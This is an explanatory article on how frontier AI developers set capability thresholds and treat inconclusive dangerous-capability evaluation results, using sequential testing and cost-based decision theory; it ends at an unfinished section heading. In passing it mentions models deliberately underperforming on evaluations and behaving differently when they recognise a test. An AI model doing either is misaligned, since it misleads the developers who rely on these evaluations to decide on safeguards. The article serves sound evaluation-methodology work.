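# Two-threshold decisions in frontier AI safety frameworks: how to treat evaluation results that neither clear a model nor show it is dangerous

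## Capability thresholds and the evaluations that test them

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and adding safeguards if a model proves dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company began rewriting in August 2026, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to do the same. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. California law now requires large developers to write one.

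Nine of those twelve contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to add stronger safeguards, such as filters on what the model will answer, limits on who may use it, and security against theft. Developers usually state the level in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, concerns models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. No test measures this directly, so someone has to decide which scores would be evidence of it. Anthropic concedes in the same document that it cannot yet say in much detail in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has reached the threshold.

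### From threat model to release

The developer starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use the model's abilities to cause a catastrophe, or how the model could cause one by itself. The developer then identifies the abilities this would require and builds evaluations, which are structured tests of those abilities. People then judge what the results mean. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The developer releases the model once the decision-makers accept the remaining risk.

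In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for large-scale cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help. At first OpenAI judged only that Astra might reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers had leaked into the training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and chained them together to take over the host machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra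 had crossed the threshold. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

A threshold could also be set on the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this alternative with examples from older industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators set two limits on the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds, since risk is what people care about, but they judged estimates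 of AI risk too unreliable to base a decision on. They advised choosing a tolerable risk, using it to help set the capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds. Developers still mostly work that way in 2026, although Google and Anthropic also publish procedures for judging the risk that remains after safeguards.

### What the evaluations measure

Automated tests are the easiest evidence to gather. Software gives the model hundreds of questions or tasks and marks the answers, and a developer can finish a round within days, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body. All of these tests are proxies for the capability of concern, and one widely used biology and cybersecurity set has "proxy" in its name. Knowing what a laboratory protocol contains is not the same as being able to carry it out,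 and a hacking puzzle with a known solution leaves out most of what an attacker faces. The score can also misrepresent the narrow skill being tested. A model may score low because it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms, or high because it has seen the questions before.

In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model, frequently using a version with weakened refusals. They can follow up on a vague answer and catch a wrong one, which software does badly. But their findings show what an expert can extract, and a novice might never ask the right question or might not notice the one error that ruins the batch. Better tools and prompting methods also keep appearing after release, so an ability that nobody could bring out at launch may be easy to bring out six months later.

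Uplift trials are the evaluations that most closely resemble the misuse developers fear. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The organisers give one group of novices the model and a comparable group only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how far each gets. The task has to be a harmless substitute for the dangerous one, and the organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone. With few participants, chance can hide a real effect. The trials are also slow. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it reported that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial and that the results remained ambiguous, in part because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

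The proxy gap is the difference between what an evaluation measures and the real-world ability that the threshold describes. It can run in either direction. Leaving out the hard parts of an attack makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and poor prompting makes it look less dangerous, so a developer cannot correct for the gap by simply lowering the score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

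### Missed dangers and false alarms

A developer can wrongly treat a model as below a threshold, which is a missed danger, or wrongly treat it as above the threshold, which is a false alarm.

A missed danger mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, the victims will be members of the public, many of whom will never have used the model. The developer would lose reputation and might be sued, but no company could compensate for harm as large as OpenAI's definition of severe harm describes.

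A false alarm can burden both the developer and its users with unnecessary safeguards. Cases where developers did add safeguards show how large these burdens can be, whether or not the danger was real. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to build stronger protections against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive told reporters that the delay could grow (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI also acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). After a false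 alarm, such safeguards add no safety, and they may reduce it where they hold up defenders.

The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may lean towards over-inclusion, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running more tests. This is surely right when an alarm only leads to more tests, but the argument is weaker when the alarm holds up a release or blocks a hospital security team, and a full comparison has to count those harms too. The company making the decision also has an incentive to avoid false alarms, because it bears their consequences promptly, while most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on others, later, if at all.

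### Four ranges that are easy to confuse

There are several kinds of intermediate case between "clearly safe" and "clearly dangerous", and discussions of frameworks tend to conflate them. Suppose a developer has a model named Heron and a test of fifty written problems, in each of which the model must identify what went wrong in a failed laboratory experiment. Heron's true success rate is the share it would solve if the supply of such problems were endless. The biologists the developer consults agree that a model with a true rate of 70% would give a novice the kind of help the capability threshold describes, and that a model at 50% would not. They disagree about the rates in between, but none of them would object much to either verdict there.

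The developer therefore designs the test to have at most a 1% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 70% or more, and at most a 1% chance of declaring a model dangerous when its true rate is 50% or less. The design guarantees no particular error rate for true rates between 50% and 70%, which is called the indifference region. This region is a range of true capability, which nobody observes directly.

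The developer observes only a score, which varies considerably by chance on a test of fifty problems. To keep both guarantees, the developer can clear Heron only at 26 correct answers or fewer (the rule-out threshold) and can declare it dangerous only at 34 or more (the rule-in threshold). Scores from 27 to 33, the undecided band, support neither conclusion.

People probably confuse the two ranges because they look similar as percentages, 50 to 70 and 54 to 66. A longer test shows the difference. With 200 problems, a single cut at 120 correct answers would satisfy both guarantees and the undecided band would disappear, but the indifference region would stay where the biologists put it. A model with a true rate of 60% would then land on either side of the cut about equally often, so the developer's verdict would look firm but be close to a coin toss. A score inside the band also doesn't show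 that Heron is inside the indifference region, because thirty correct out of fifty is compatible with true rates from about 46% to 72%.

A safety buffer addresses a different risk, that the model will change before it is next tested. Further training or better tools could raise Heron's success rate by many percentage points in a few months. The developer therefore sets an alarm at 20 correct answers, or 40%, well below the 70% it fears, and starts preparations if Heron reaches it. A score of 22 can then both clear Heron for now and set off the alarm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to catch a model that might reach those levels before the next full assessment.

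The last kind of middle is an intermediate tier, a level of capability with its own safeguards. For example, a model with a true rate of 30% might already be able to help with smaller attacks, and the developer might want identity checks and logging from that level up. Google added tiers of this sort in April 2026 for harm that would be significant but not severe. Unlike leaving a model in the undecided band, putting it in a tier means the developer has determined what it can do. The British nuclear range between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" is more like a tier in this respect, since it describes a moderate amount of risk rather than uncertainty about the amount. However, tests can also fail to show which side of a tier's boundary a model is on. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it examined belonged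 in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks.

| | What it describes | For Heron | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference region | True capability | True success rate between 50% and 70% | New expert views on which levels matter |
| Undecided band | Observed results | 27 to 33 correct out of 50 | More problems, or different error limits |
| Safety buffer | Distance from the alarm to the feared level | From a score of 40% up to a true rate of 70% | Faster progress, or longer gaps between tests |
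| Intermediate tier | True capability with its own safeguards | True success rate from 30% up to the main threshold | A new view of which lesser harms need safeguards |

Now suppose Heron scores 30. A model with a true rate below 30% would almost never do so well, so the alarm has gone off and the identity checks and logging apply. The developer still can't tell whether Heron has crossed the main threshold. Writing 150 more problems would measure Heron's skill at written laboratory problems more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the proxy gap.

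Developers get stuck in this second way at least as much as in the first. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Other developers could have read the same results differently, and a framework with a single threshold gives them little guidance. This leaves open whether a framework should state in advance which results would count as inconclusive, and what a developer should do with a model that produces them.

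## How a test with two thresholds works

A developer can calculate the cutoffs for inconclusive results once it has decided which true success rates it needs to tell apart and how often it can tolerate each kind of mistake. Statisticians developed the method for factories, where inspectors had to accept or reject whole shipments after checking a small part of each.

### Acceptance sampling

An inspector draws n parts at random from a large lot, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if there are c or fewer. If a fraction p of the whole lot is defective, the chance of acceptance is

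P(accept) = Σ C(n, d) pᵈ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to pick d parts out of n. A graph of this chance against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page from the American standards agency's statistics handbook, works one out for 52 parts with up to 3 defects allowed. The inspector accepts 99.8% of lots in which 1% of the parts are defective, 93% of lots at 3%, half of lots at 7%, and 11.5% of lots at 12%.

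To design a plan, the buyer and seller name an acceptable level of defects, p0, and an unacceptable one, p1. They also set limits on the chance of rejecting a lot at p0 (α, the producer's risk) and the chance of accepting a lot at p1 (β, the consumer's risk). A computer then searches for the smallest n, with its matching c, that respects both limits.

In a dangerous-capability test, the model corresponds to the lot and a solved task to a defect. So α limits the chance of a false alarm, and β limits the chance of missing a dangerous model. The two mistakes are rarely equally serious, so the limits can differ, but 5% for each is enough to show how the test works.

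Suppose the developer of Heron builds a second test, in which the model must plan whole experiments. The biologists wouldn't worry about a model that succeeds at 50% of such tasks (p0 = 0.5) but would worry about one that succeeds at 80% (p1 = 0.8). The smallest fixed test that keeps both error rates at or below 5% has 28 tasks, and the developer declares the model dangerous if it succeeds at 19 or more. The curve for this test is as follows.

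| Heron's true success rate | 50% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the developer clears it | 96% | 74% | 54% | 32% | 4% |

### What a single cutoff hides

Like the 200-problem version of Heron's first test, the 28-task test gives every model a verdict. When a model's true rate is 65%, that verdict is barely better than a coin toss, but a test with one cutoff has no category for uncertain results.

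The developer can't demand low rates of both kinds of error right up to a single threshold of 65% and still get a verdict every time. Models with true rates of 64.9% and 65.1% produce almost the same spread of scores, so any cutoff that clears the weaker model 95% of the time will clear the stronger one nearly as often, when it should catch the stronger one 95% of the time. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010), a survey of methods for testing computer systems by repeated simulation, gives this as the reason for having an indifference region. The region extends a small distance δ to either side of the threshold, and the tester limits the error rates only outside it.

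The developer can make the region narrower, but the test then needs many more tasks. If the biologists cared about the difference between 60% and 70%, a fixed test with the same error limits would need about 250 tasks instead of 28, roughly nine times as many for a region one third as wide. If a framework publishes only one threshold, whoever designs the test chooses the width.

### Wald's test, one task at a time

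During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two shell designs by firing them in pairs. *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture on the economics teaching site QuantEcon, describes the standard statistical advice, which was to fix the number of rounds in advance, say 1,000, and to declare design A better if it won more than 53% of them and design B better if A won fewer than 47%. A result between those figures favoured neither design, so an undecided band was already ordinary practice. Captain Garret Schuyler thought the fixed number of rounds was wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer would often see the answer after a few hundred rounds and stop.

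Two statisticians on the project, Allen Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman, couldn't fully solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the solution, now known as the sequential probability ratio test. The tester looks at the evidence after every observation and either accepts, rejects or carries on. For Heron it works like this:

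1. The developer fixes p0 = 0.5, p1 = 0.8 and α = β = 0.05, and shuffles the tasks, so that a run of easy ones at the start can't settle the matter.
2. After each task the developer works out how much likelier the result would be from a model at 80% than from a model at 50%. A success is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely, and a failure is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely.
3. These ratios multiply as the results come in. It is easier to add their natural logarithms, so each success adds 0.47 to a running total and each failure subtracts 0.92.
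4. If the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 19 = 2.94, the developer stops and declares Heron dangerous. If the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.94, the developer stops and clears it. Anywhere in between, Heron gets another task.

Seven successes or four failures in a row would end the test. If Heron instead solves two tasks, fails the third and then solves the next seven, its total after nine tasks is 2.84, just short of the boundary. The tenth result raises the total to 3.31, which crosses the boundary and ends the test.

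Wald also found a quick way to estimate how many tasks such a test needs on average. If Heron's true rate is 50%, the total falls by an average of 0.223 per task. It ends near −2.94 in 95% of tests and near +2.94 in the other 5%, so its average final value is about −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.223 gives about 12 tasks. The same calculation for a true rate of 80% gives about 14. Both are around half the 28 tasks in the fixed test.

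These estimates assume that the total lands exactly on a boundary, but it usually overshoots. Because of this, Wald's simple formulas for the boundaries don't strictly guarantee the two error rates, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. In Heron's case, the formulas are conservative. Calculated exactly, both error rates are just under 4%, and the tests run a few tasks longer than estimated.

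Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, with exact boundaries, no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the truth is p0 or p1. The proof doesn't cover models whose true value lies between p0 and p1, where the test does much worse.

At a true rate of about 66%, Heron's successes and failures cancel out on average, so the total moves only by chance until it crosses one boundary or the other. This takes about 20 tasks on average by Wald's approximation. If the region runs from 60% to 70% instead, each success adds only 0.15 and each failure subtracts 0.29. The average then rises to about 195 tasks in the middle of the region, compared with roughly 120 at either end.

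A sequential test can need more tasks on average than a fixed one. With error limits of one in a thousand, which a developer might well want for a catastrophic risk, Wald's approximation gives an average of 111 tasks in the middle of the 50–80% region, while a fixed test would need fewer than 100. Statisticians have designed tests that reduce this worst-case average but need slightly more observations at other true rates. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) compares such tests for true rates of 30% and 50% with 5% error limits. The worst-case average was 56.9 observations with Wald's approximate boundaries and 45.2 with the best alternative.

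Ordinary AI benchmarks show the same pattern. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of leading image-and-text models, stopping each comparison once the difference was statistically clear. Stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the work when two models were more than 2 points apart, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the entire benchmark. When the researchers counted any two models within 2 points of each other as equal, near ties took much less testing to settle.

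### The indifference region and the running total

In Wald's test, the indifference region is fixed at true rates of 50% to 80%, while the zone in which testing continues depends on the results so far and changes with every task.

The total is in this zone, between −2.94 and 2.94, when the number of successes is within about 2.1 of 66% of the tasks tried. After 20 tasks, testing continues if Heron has solved 12 to 15 of them, or 60% to 75%. After 40 tasks, it continues if Heron has solved 25 to 28, or 62.5% to 70%. The zone therefore narrows as a percentage of the tasks tried, although its width in successes stays the same. The indifference region remains 50% to 80%.

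Even teaching material can easily confuse being indifferent to which conclusion a test reaches with being unwilling to reach one. Frick (2005), in *Make Decisions with Sequential Observations*, explains Wald's test with a pupil who counts as able to solve quadratic equations at a success rate of 97% and as unable at 80%. Frick describes the teacher as unwilling to decide when the rate is in between. But a teacher who follows Wald's procedure to the end will decide about a pupil at 90%, usually after more questions than for other pupils. Legay and Delahaye more accurately describe the tester as indifferent to which conclusion follows.

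Wald's test therefore has no permanent undecided band. It ends in a verdict with probability one, although nobody can say beforehand how many tasks that will take. A real developer has a finite supply of tasks and a release date, so the test may have to stop while the total is still between the two thresholds. If Heron's developer has written only 20 tasks, and Heron has solved 14 when they run out, the total is 1.08 and the developer can accurately report only that the test didn't settle the question.

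*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) builds this outcome into a method for comparing robot control programs. Each trial takes human effort, and 50 trials can be a lot. The evaluator fixes a maximum number in advance. If the evidence is still weak after that many trials, the method returns no verdict, and the evaluator may add trials later without invalidating the statistics.

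That last option is allowed in a sequential design but not in an ordinary fixed test. If a developer runs 28 tasks, dislikes the result, runs ten more and checks again, each check is another opportunity to get the result it wants by chance. Arviv and colleagues call this peeking. A tester can make it safe by using stricter cutoffs at every look, but has to plan for that from the start.

### One capability threshold, two cutoffs

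Frameworks generally state one capability threshold, so a developer may not have a p0 and p1, but it can still derive two cutoffs for the test score. With a threshold of 65% and a test of 50 tasks, the developer clears the model only if a model whose true success rate is exactly 65% would score that low or lower less than 5% of the time. It declares the model dangerous only if such a model would score that high or higher less than 5% of the time. The rule-out threshold is then 26 successes and the rule-in threshold is 39. Scores from 27 to 38, or 54% to 76%, are undecided.

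With 200 tasks, scores from 119 to 141 (roughly 60% to 70%) are undecided. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the width of this range in percentage points.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same construction for commercial AI agents, where a high score is the good outcome. The verdict is a pass if the whole 95% confidence interval lies at or above the required success rate, a fail if the whole interval lies below it, and inconclusive otherwise. If the requirement is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs gets "inconclusive" after 50 runs and after 100, but passes after 200 because more runs narrow the interval.

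A band of this kind gets narrower with more tasks but never disappears. However long the test, a model exactly at 65% will score inside the band at least nine times in ten, because the developer allows at most a 5% chance of a score above it and a 5% chance of a score below it. Heron's first test could lose its band at 200 problems only because it had no error limits between 50% and 70%. A developer who wants both limits to hold right up to the threshold has to accept that some models will get no verdict. Giving every model a verdict would make some of those verdicts close to arbitrary.

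### Sampling error and the proxy gap

All of these calculations deal with sampling error, the luck involved in trying a limited number of tasks. They also assume that the tasks are independent. Two hundred tasks written as slight variations on fifty originals provide less information than two hundred independent tasks would. Sampling error is easy to calculate and, for automated tests, often easy to reduce, but the proxy gap is hard to calculate and hard to reduce.

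Now suppose the 65% threshold applies to the real steps of making a weapon. Nobody can responsibly have the model attempt those steps, so the developer uses written tasks instead. Assume the gap between a model's success rate on the written tasks and its rate on the real steps averages zero across models, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a figure invented for illustration). The gap is fixed for a given model and set of tasks, so averaging over more tasks of the same kind doesn't remove it.

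Adding the two sources of error together, the undecided band extends on either side of the threshold by

1.645 × √(0.65 × 0.35/n + 0.10²)

where n is the number of tasks and 1.645 is the multiple of the standard deviation that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution.

| Number of tasks | Half-width from sampling error alone | Half-width with the proxy gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points | 19.8 points |
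| 200 | 5.5 points | 17.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1.8 points | 16.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 16.4 points |

Even with unlimited tasks, scores between about 49% and 81% would remain undecided. Going from 50 tasks to 2,000 removes most of the sampling error but narrows the undecided range by only about a sixth. With these numbers, the proxy gap is larger than the sampling error once the test has 23 tasks. A developer who reports a score of 58% on 2,000 tasks, with a confidence interval of two points either way, has measured the proxy precisely, but the result is still undecided because the interval doesn't include the proxy gap.

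Adding different kinds of test helps more than adding questions. If the developer averaged four tests whose gaps were unrelated, the gap would shrink by half, and the band with unlimited tasks would extend about 8 points each way. But the gaps are probably related. Four sets of written questions all leave out manual skill, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. A practical laboratory exercise would be a more useful second test than another thousand questions.

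Factories have a much milder version of this problem. The inspector tests the same parts that the customer will use, so a crack found in the sample is a defect the customer cares about. If the sample leaves doubt, the factory can check every part. In NIST's example using the 52-part plan, inspectors check every part of each rejected lot and replace the defective ones. On average, no more than about 3.7% of the parts shipped are then defective, whatever the quality of the incoming lots. Exhaustive testing has no equivalent for a dangerous capability, because asking a model every conceivable written question would still leave the proxy gap in place.

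A factory also learns over the years how well its inspections predict problems, because customers return bad parts. Misuse severe enough to concern a frontier framework will, one hopes, be too rare to ever produce such a record, so a developer that clears a model may go years without learning whether it was right. It has to estimate the size of the proxy gap from uplift trials and expert judgement, which are themselves imperfect. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which machine parts can't do.

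The two cutoffs can still be useful, but the band a statistician derives from the number of tasks is the narrowest the evidence could support. A developer that sets its cutoffs from sampling error alone assumes, usually without saying so, that the proxy gap is zero. Anthropic's cutoffs of 50% and 80% for some of its 2025 biology tests applied to scores, while Heron's 50% and 80% are true rates, so the two pairs can't be compared directly.

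### Sequential testing of AI systems in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute has published software that ends an evaluation once a 97% interval around the score is less than 5 points wide (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine trial settings, this would have eliminated between 57% and 97% of about 2,000 planned runs, and scores from the shortened tests stayed within 2.2 points of the full-test scores. If a model appears to succeed less than 1% of the time, the program treats the interval as five times wider and continues testing, since even one success at a dangerous task could matter. The stopping rule doesn't depend on which side of a capability threshold the score falls, so a developer would still need a rule for turning the score into a decision.

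*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing method with separate stopping rules for passing and failing. The auditor looks for weak spots, which are types of case that make up at least 5% of the total and on which the system scores below a required level. The auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results and keeps two running scores. One measures the evidence that a weak spot exists, and in its simplest form it is Wald's likelihood ratio. The other measures the evidence that the search will not find one. The audit ends when either score reaches 20, which keeps the error rate at 5%. If neither score reaches 20 before the cases run out, the result is inconclusive.

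The auditor can fail a model at any time, but can pass it only after using up a search budget fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can do better than guessing before that budget is used up.

They tried the method on a language model that picks out facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. They compared the model with human readers on 81 notes and 28 categories of fact, for a total of 2,268 comparisons, and set the required accuracy at 83%. The model agreed with the humans 88% of the time overall, so a test of its average would have been reassuring, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditor had no access to the category labels but learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The best version of the method detected the failures most often, and it needed fewer notes than any other auditor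 except one that was told beforehand where to look.

The method protects much less well against an auditor who searches badly. In a separate experiment, the researchers used a set of difficult science questions to simulate a model with degraded performance in chemistry. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan frequently passed this model. Those verdicts were statistically valid, since the model had passed the audit it was given, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a pass for proof that the model has no weak spots. A developer testing for a dangerous ability could make the same mistake. If its staff don't know how to draw the ability out of the model, they can choose both thresholds well, follow the stopping rule exactly, and still clear a model that is above the capability threshold.

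## How the costs of error set the two thresholds

The tests described so far take their error limits as given. To justify a limit of 5% or one in a thousand, a developer has to compare how bad each kind of mistake would be. The method comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two cutoffs on the probability of disease for a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis. Below the "testing threshold", the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor treats at once and spares the patient the risks of the test. In between, the doctor runs the test and follows the result. A developer can derive its undecided band the same way, with a dangerous model in place of the disease and safeguards in place of the treatment.

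### Three options and what they cost

Let q be the probability, given the evidence so far, that a model is above the capability threshold. If the developer releases it without extra safeguards, the loss is L if the model is above the threshold and zero otherwise, so the expected loss is qL. L is the average harm that the safeguards would have prevented, allowing for the chance that nobody attempts the misuse. Adding the safeguards causes a loss of C in either case.

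The developer can also pay T for one more test and add safeguards only if the result is positive. The test catches a dangerous model with probability s (its sensitivity) and clears a safe one with probability r (its specificity). The expected cost is then

T + q[sC + (1 − s)L] + (1 − q)(1 − r)C

Testing is cheaper than releasing when this is less than qL, and cheaper than adding safeguards when it is less than C. Solving for q gives the two edges:

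q_low = (T + (1 − r)C) / (sL − (s + r − 1)C)

q_high = (rC − T) / ((1 − s)L + (s + r − 1)C)

The costs can be in any unit, because only their ratios matter. Suppose that for Heron L = 100, C = 5 and T = 0.5, and that the test has s = 0.9 and r = 0.8. Then q_low is 1.5/86.5, or about 1.7%, and q_high is 3.5/13.5, or about 26%.

| Probability that Heron is dangerous | Release | Add safeguards | Test first |
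|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **1.0** | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 5.0 | **2.2** |
| 15% | 15.0 | 5.0 | **3.5** |
| 40% | 40.0 | **5.0** | 6.9 |

If no test were available, the developer would add safeguards whenever q was above C/L, which is 5% here. The test is useless when q is far from 5%, because neither result would move it across that threshold. At q = 40%, a negative result would lower the probability only to about 8%, and the developer would still want the safeguards. At q = 1%, a positive result would raise it only to about 4%, and the developer would still release without them. If the test cost nothing, the band would run from 1.2% to 30%, the range in which the result can affect the decision. The test's cost narrows the band a little from both sides.

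### Tests that are not worth running

Now suppose the only available test costs 3 and has s = r = 0.7. The formulas put q_low at 6.6% and q_high at 1.6%. Because q_low is above q_high, testing is not the best choice at any probability. Even at q = 5%, where the developer has the most to learn, testing has an expected cost of 6.1, compared with 5 for adding safeguards. The best rule is a single cutoff at C/L, with safeguards above 5% and release below.

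A test can save at most

(s + r − 1) × C × (1 − C/L)

and the band exists only if T is smaller than this. The limit is about 3.3 for the better test and 1.9 for the worse one. A perfect test would be worth 4.75, slightly less than the safeguards themselves. So a developer should never spend more on testing a model than it would spend on simply protecting it, at least if the model is all it will learn about.

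This counts against slow evaluations, because T includes the cost of delay. If a laboratory trial holds up a release for months, the delay may well cost more than the safeguards would. Testing is also less worthwhile when safeguards cost little. With C = 0.5, even the better test isn't worth its cost, and a company that has already built its filters for an earlier model may be close to that level. A slow trial can still be worthwhile if it shows how well quick tests predict real-world ability, since the developer can use the finding on later models. In that case T should be spread over all the models the finding is used for.

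Weak evaluations are harder to handle, because s and r must describe how the test performs on this model, given the results already in. A fourth set of written biology questions may have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 across models in general. But if Heron has already done well on three sets with much the same proxy gap, it will probably do well on the fourth whether or not it is dangerous. Then s + r would be close to 1, and the test would be worth almost nothing.

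### When the model is in use during the test

The calculation assumes that Heron is not released without the extra safeguards until the test result is in. If customers are already using it without them, a dangerous model can do harm before the test catches it. If the test takes a tenth of the time over which L and C would build up, and T is still 0.5, the band runs from 1.8% to 16%. The lower edge has barely moved, but the upper edge has fallen by ten points, because the expected harm during the test rises with the probability that the model is dangerous. If the test takes half of that time, the band shrinks to between 2.3% and 7%.

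The developer could instead turn the safeguards on during the test and remove them after a negative result. With a test lasting a tenth of the time, the band then runs from 2.2% to 25%, almost as wide as if the model's release had waited for the result. The safeguards are worth having during the test only if the probability that the model is dangerous is above the old single cutoff, C/L. So even a developer with a wide band needs a rule for what happens during the test, and in this example the rule would require safeguards from 5% upwards, which covers most of the band.

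A developer that publishes a model's weights can't add safeguards to copies that other people have downloaded, so a test after release won't prevent any of the harm those copies could do.

### Where doctors put their thresholds

Doctors have had forty years to use this method, but it is not clear that they follow it. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis at which treatment becomes worthwhile, in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. The threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the drugs was around 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%, while the threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%.

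The clinicians' estimates of the separate risks led to about the same threshold as figures from the medical literature, so De Rooij and colleagues suspect that the gap arises when people combine the estimates. Clinicians seem to give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by withholding treatment. Adding cost and regret to the Rwandan calculation raised the calculated threshold to 11.9%. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since clinics face pressures that the formula leaves out. But a safety committee that judges by intuition whether a model "probably" needs safeguards could be wrong by a similar factor, and writing the calculation down would at least show where its members disagree.

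Doctors adjust their thresholds to the stakes. Another study in the review presented clinicians with imaginary patients who had HIV and possible tuberculosis. For stable hospital patients, their answers implied that they would test when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients given the same test, the range was 0.08% to 23%. Both thresholds were lower when a missed diagnosis could quickly kill, so the doctors were willing to treat unstable patients without testing at probabilities where they would have tested stable ones.

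### Classifiers that can abstain

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied the same choice for machines that recognise patterns. In the standard version of the problem, the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label, and c for withholding a label. The best rule is to withhold the label when the most likely class has a probability of 1 − c or less. With two classes and c = 0.1, the classifier withholds the label when the probability of the first class is between 10% and 90%.

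The band is symmetrical because both mistakes cost the same. If a missed danger cost 100, a false alarm 5 and an abstention 1, the band would run from 1% to 80%. The band can also disappear, as it did with the expensive test. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) keeps c, the cost of abstaining, below 0.5 for this kind of problem, because at 0.5 or above, guessing between two classes would cost no more than abstaining.

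Rejected cases are usually simple to handle. In medical diagnosis, for example, the software can pass them to a human expert, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. The expert can often decide the case, and the cost c is roughly the price of their time. An AI developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has probably consulted its experts already. It can't treat c as fixed, because the cost of staying undecided depends on what the model is doing in the meantime.

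Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish two reasons to abstain, and both apply to frontier models. A case can be ambiguous because the available measurements don't separate the classes, as happens with the proxy gap, or it can be unlike anything in the data used to build the classifier. Each new frontier model is somewhat novel in this second sense, since the developer learned how to interpret test scores by testing weaker models.

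### Guard bands in measurement

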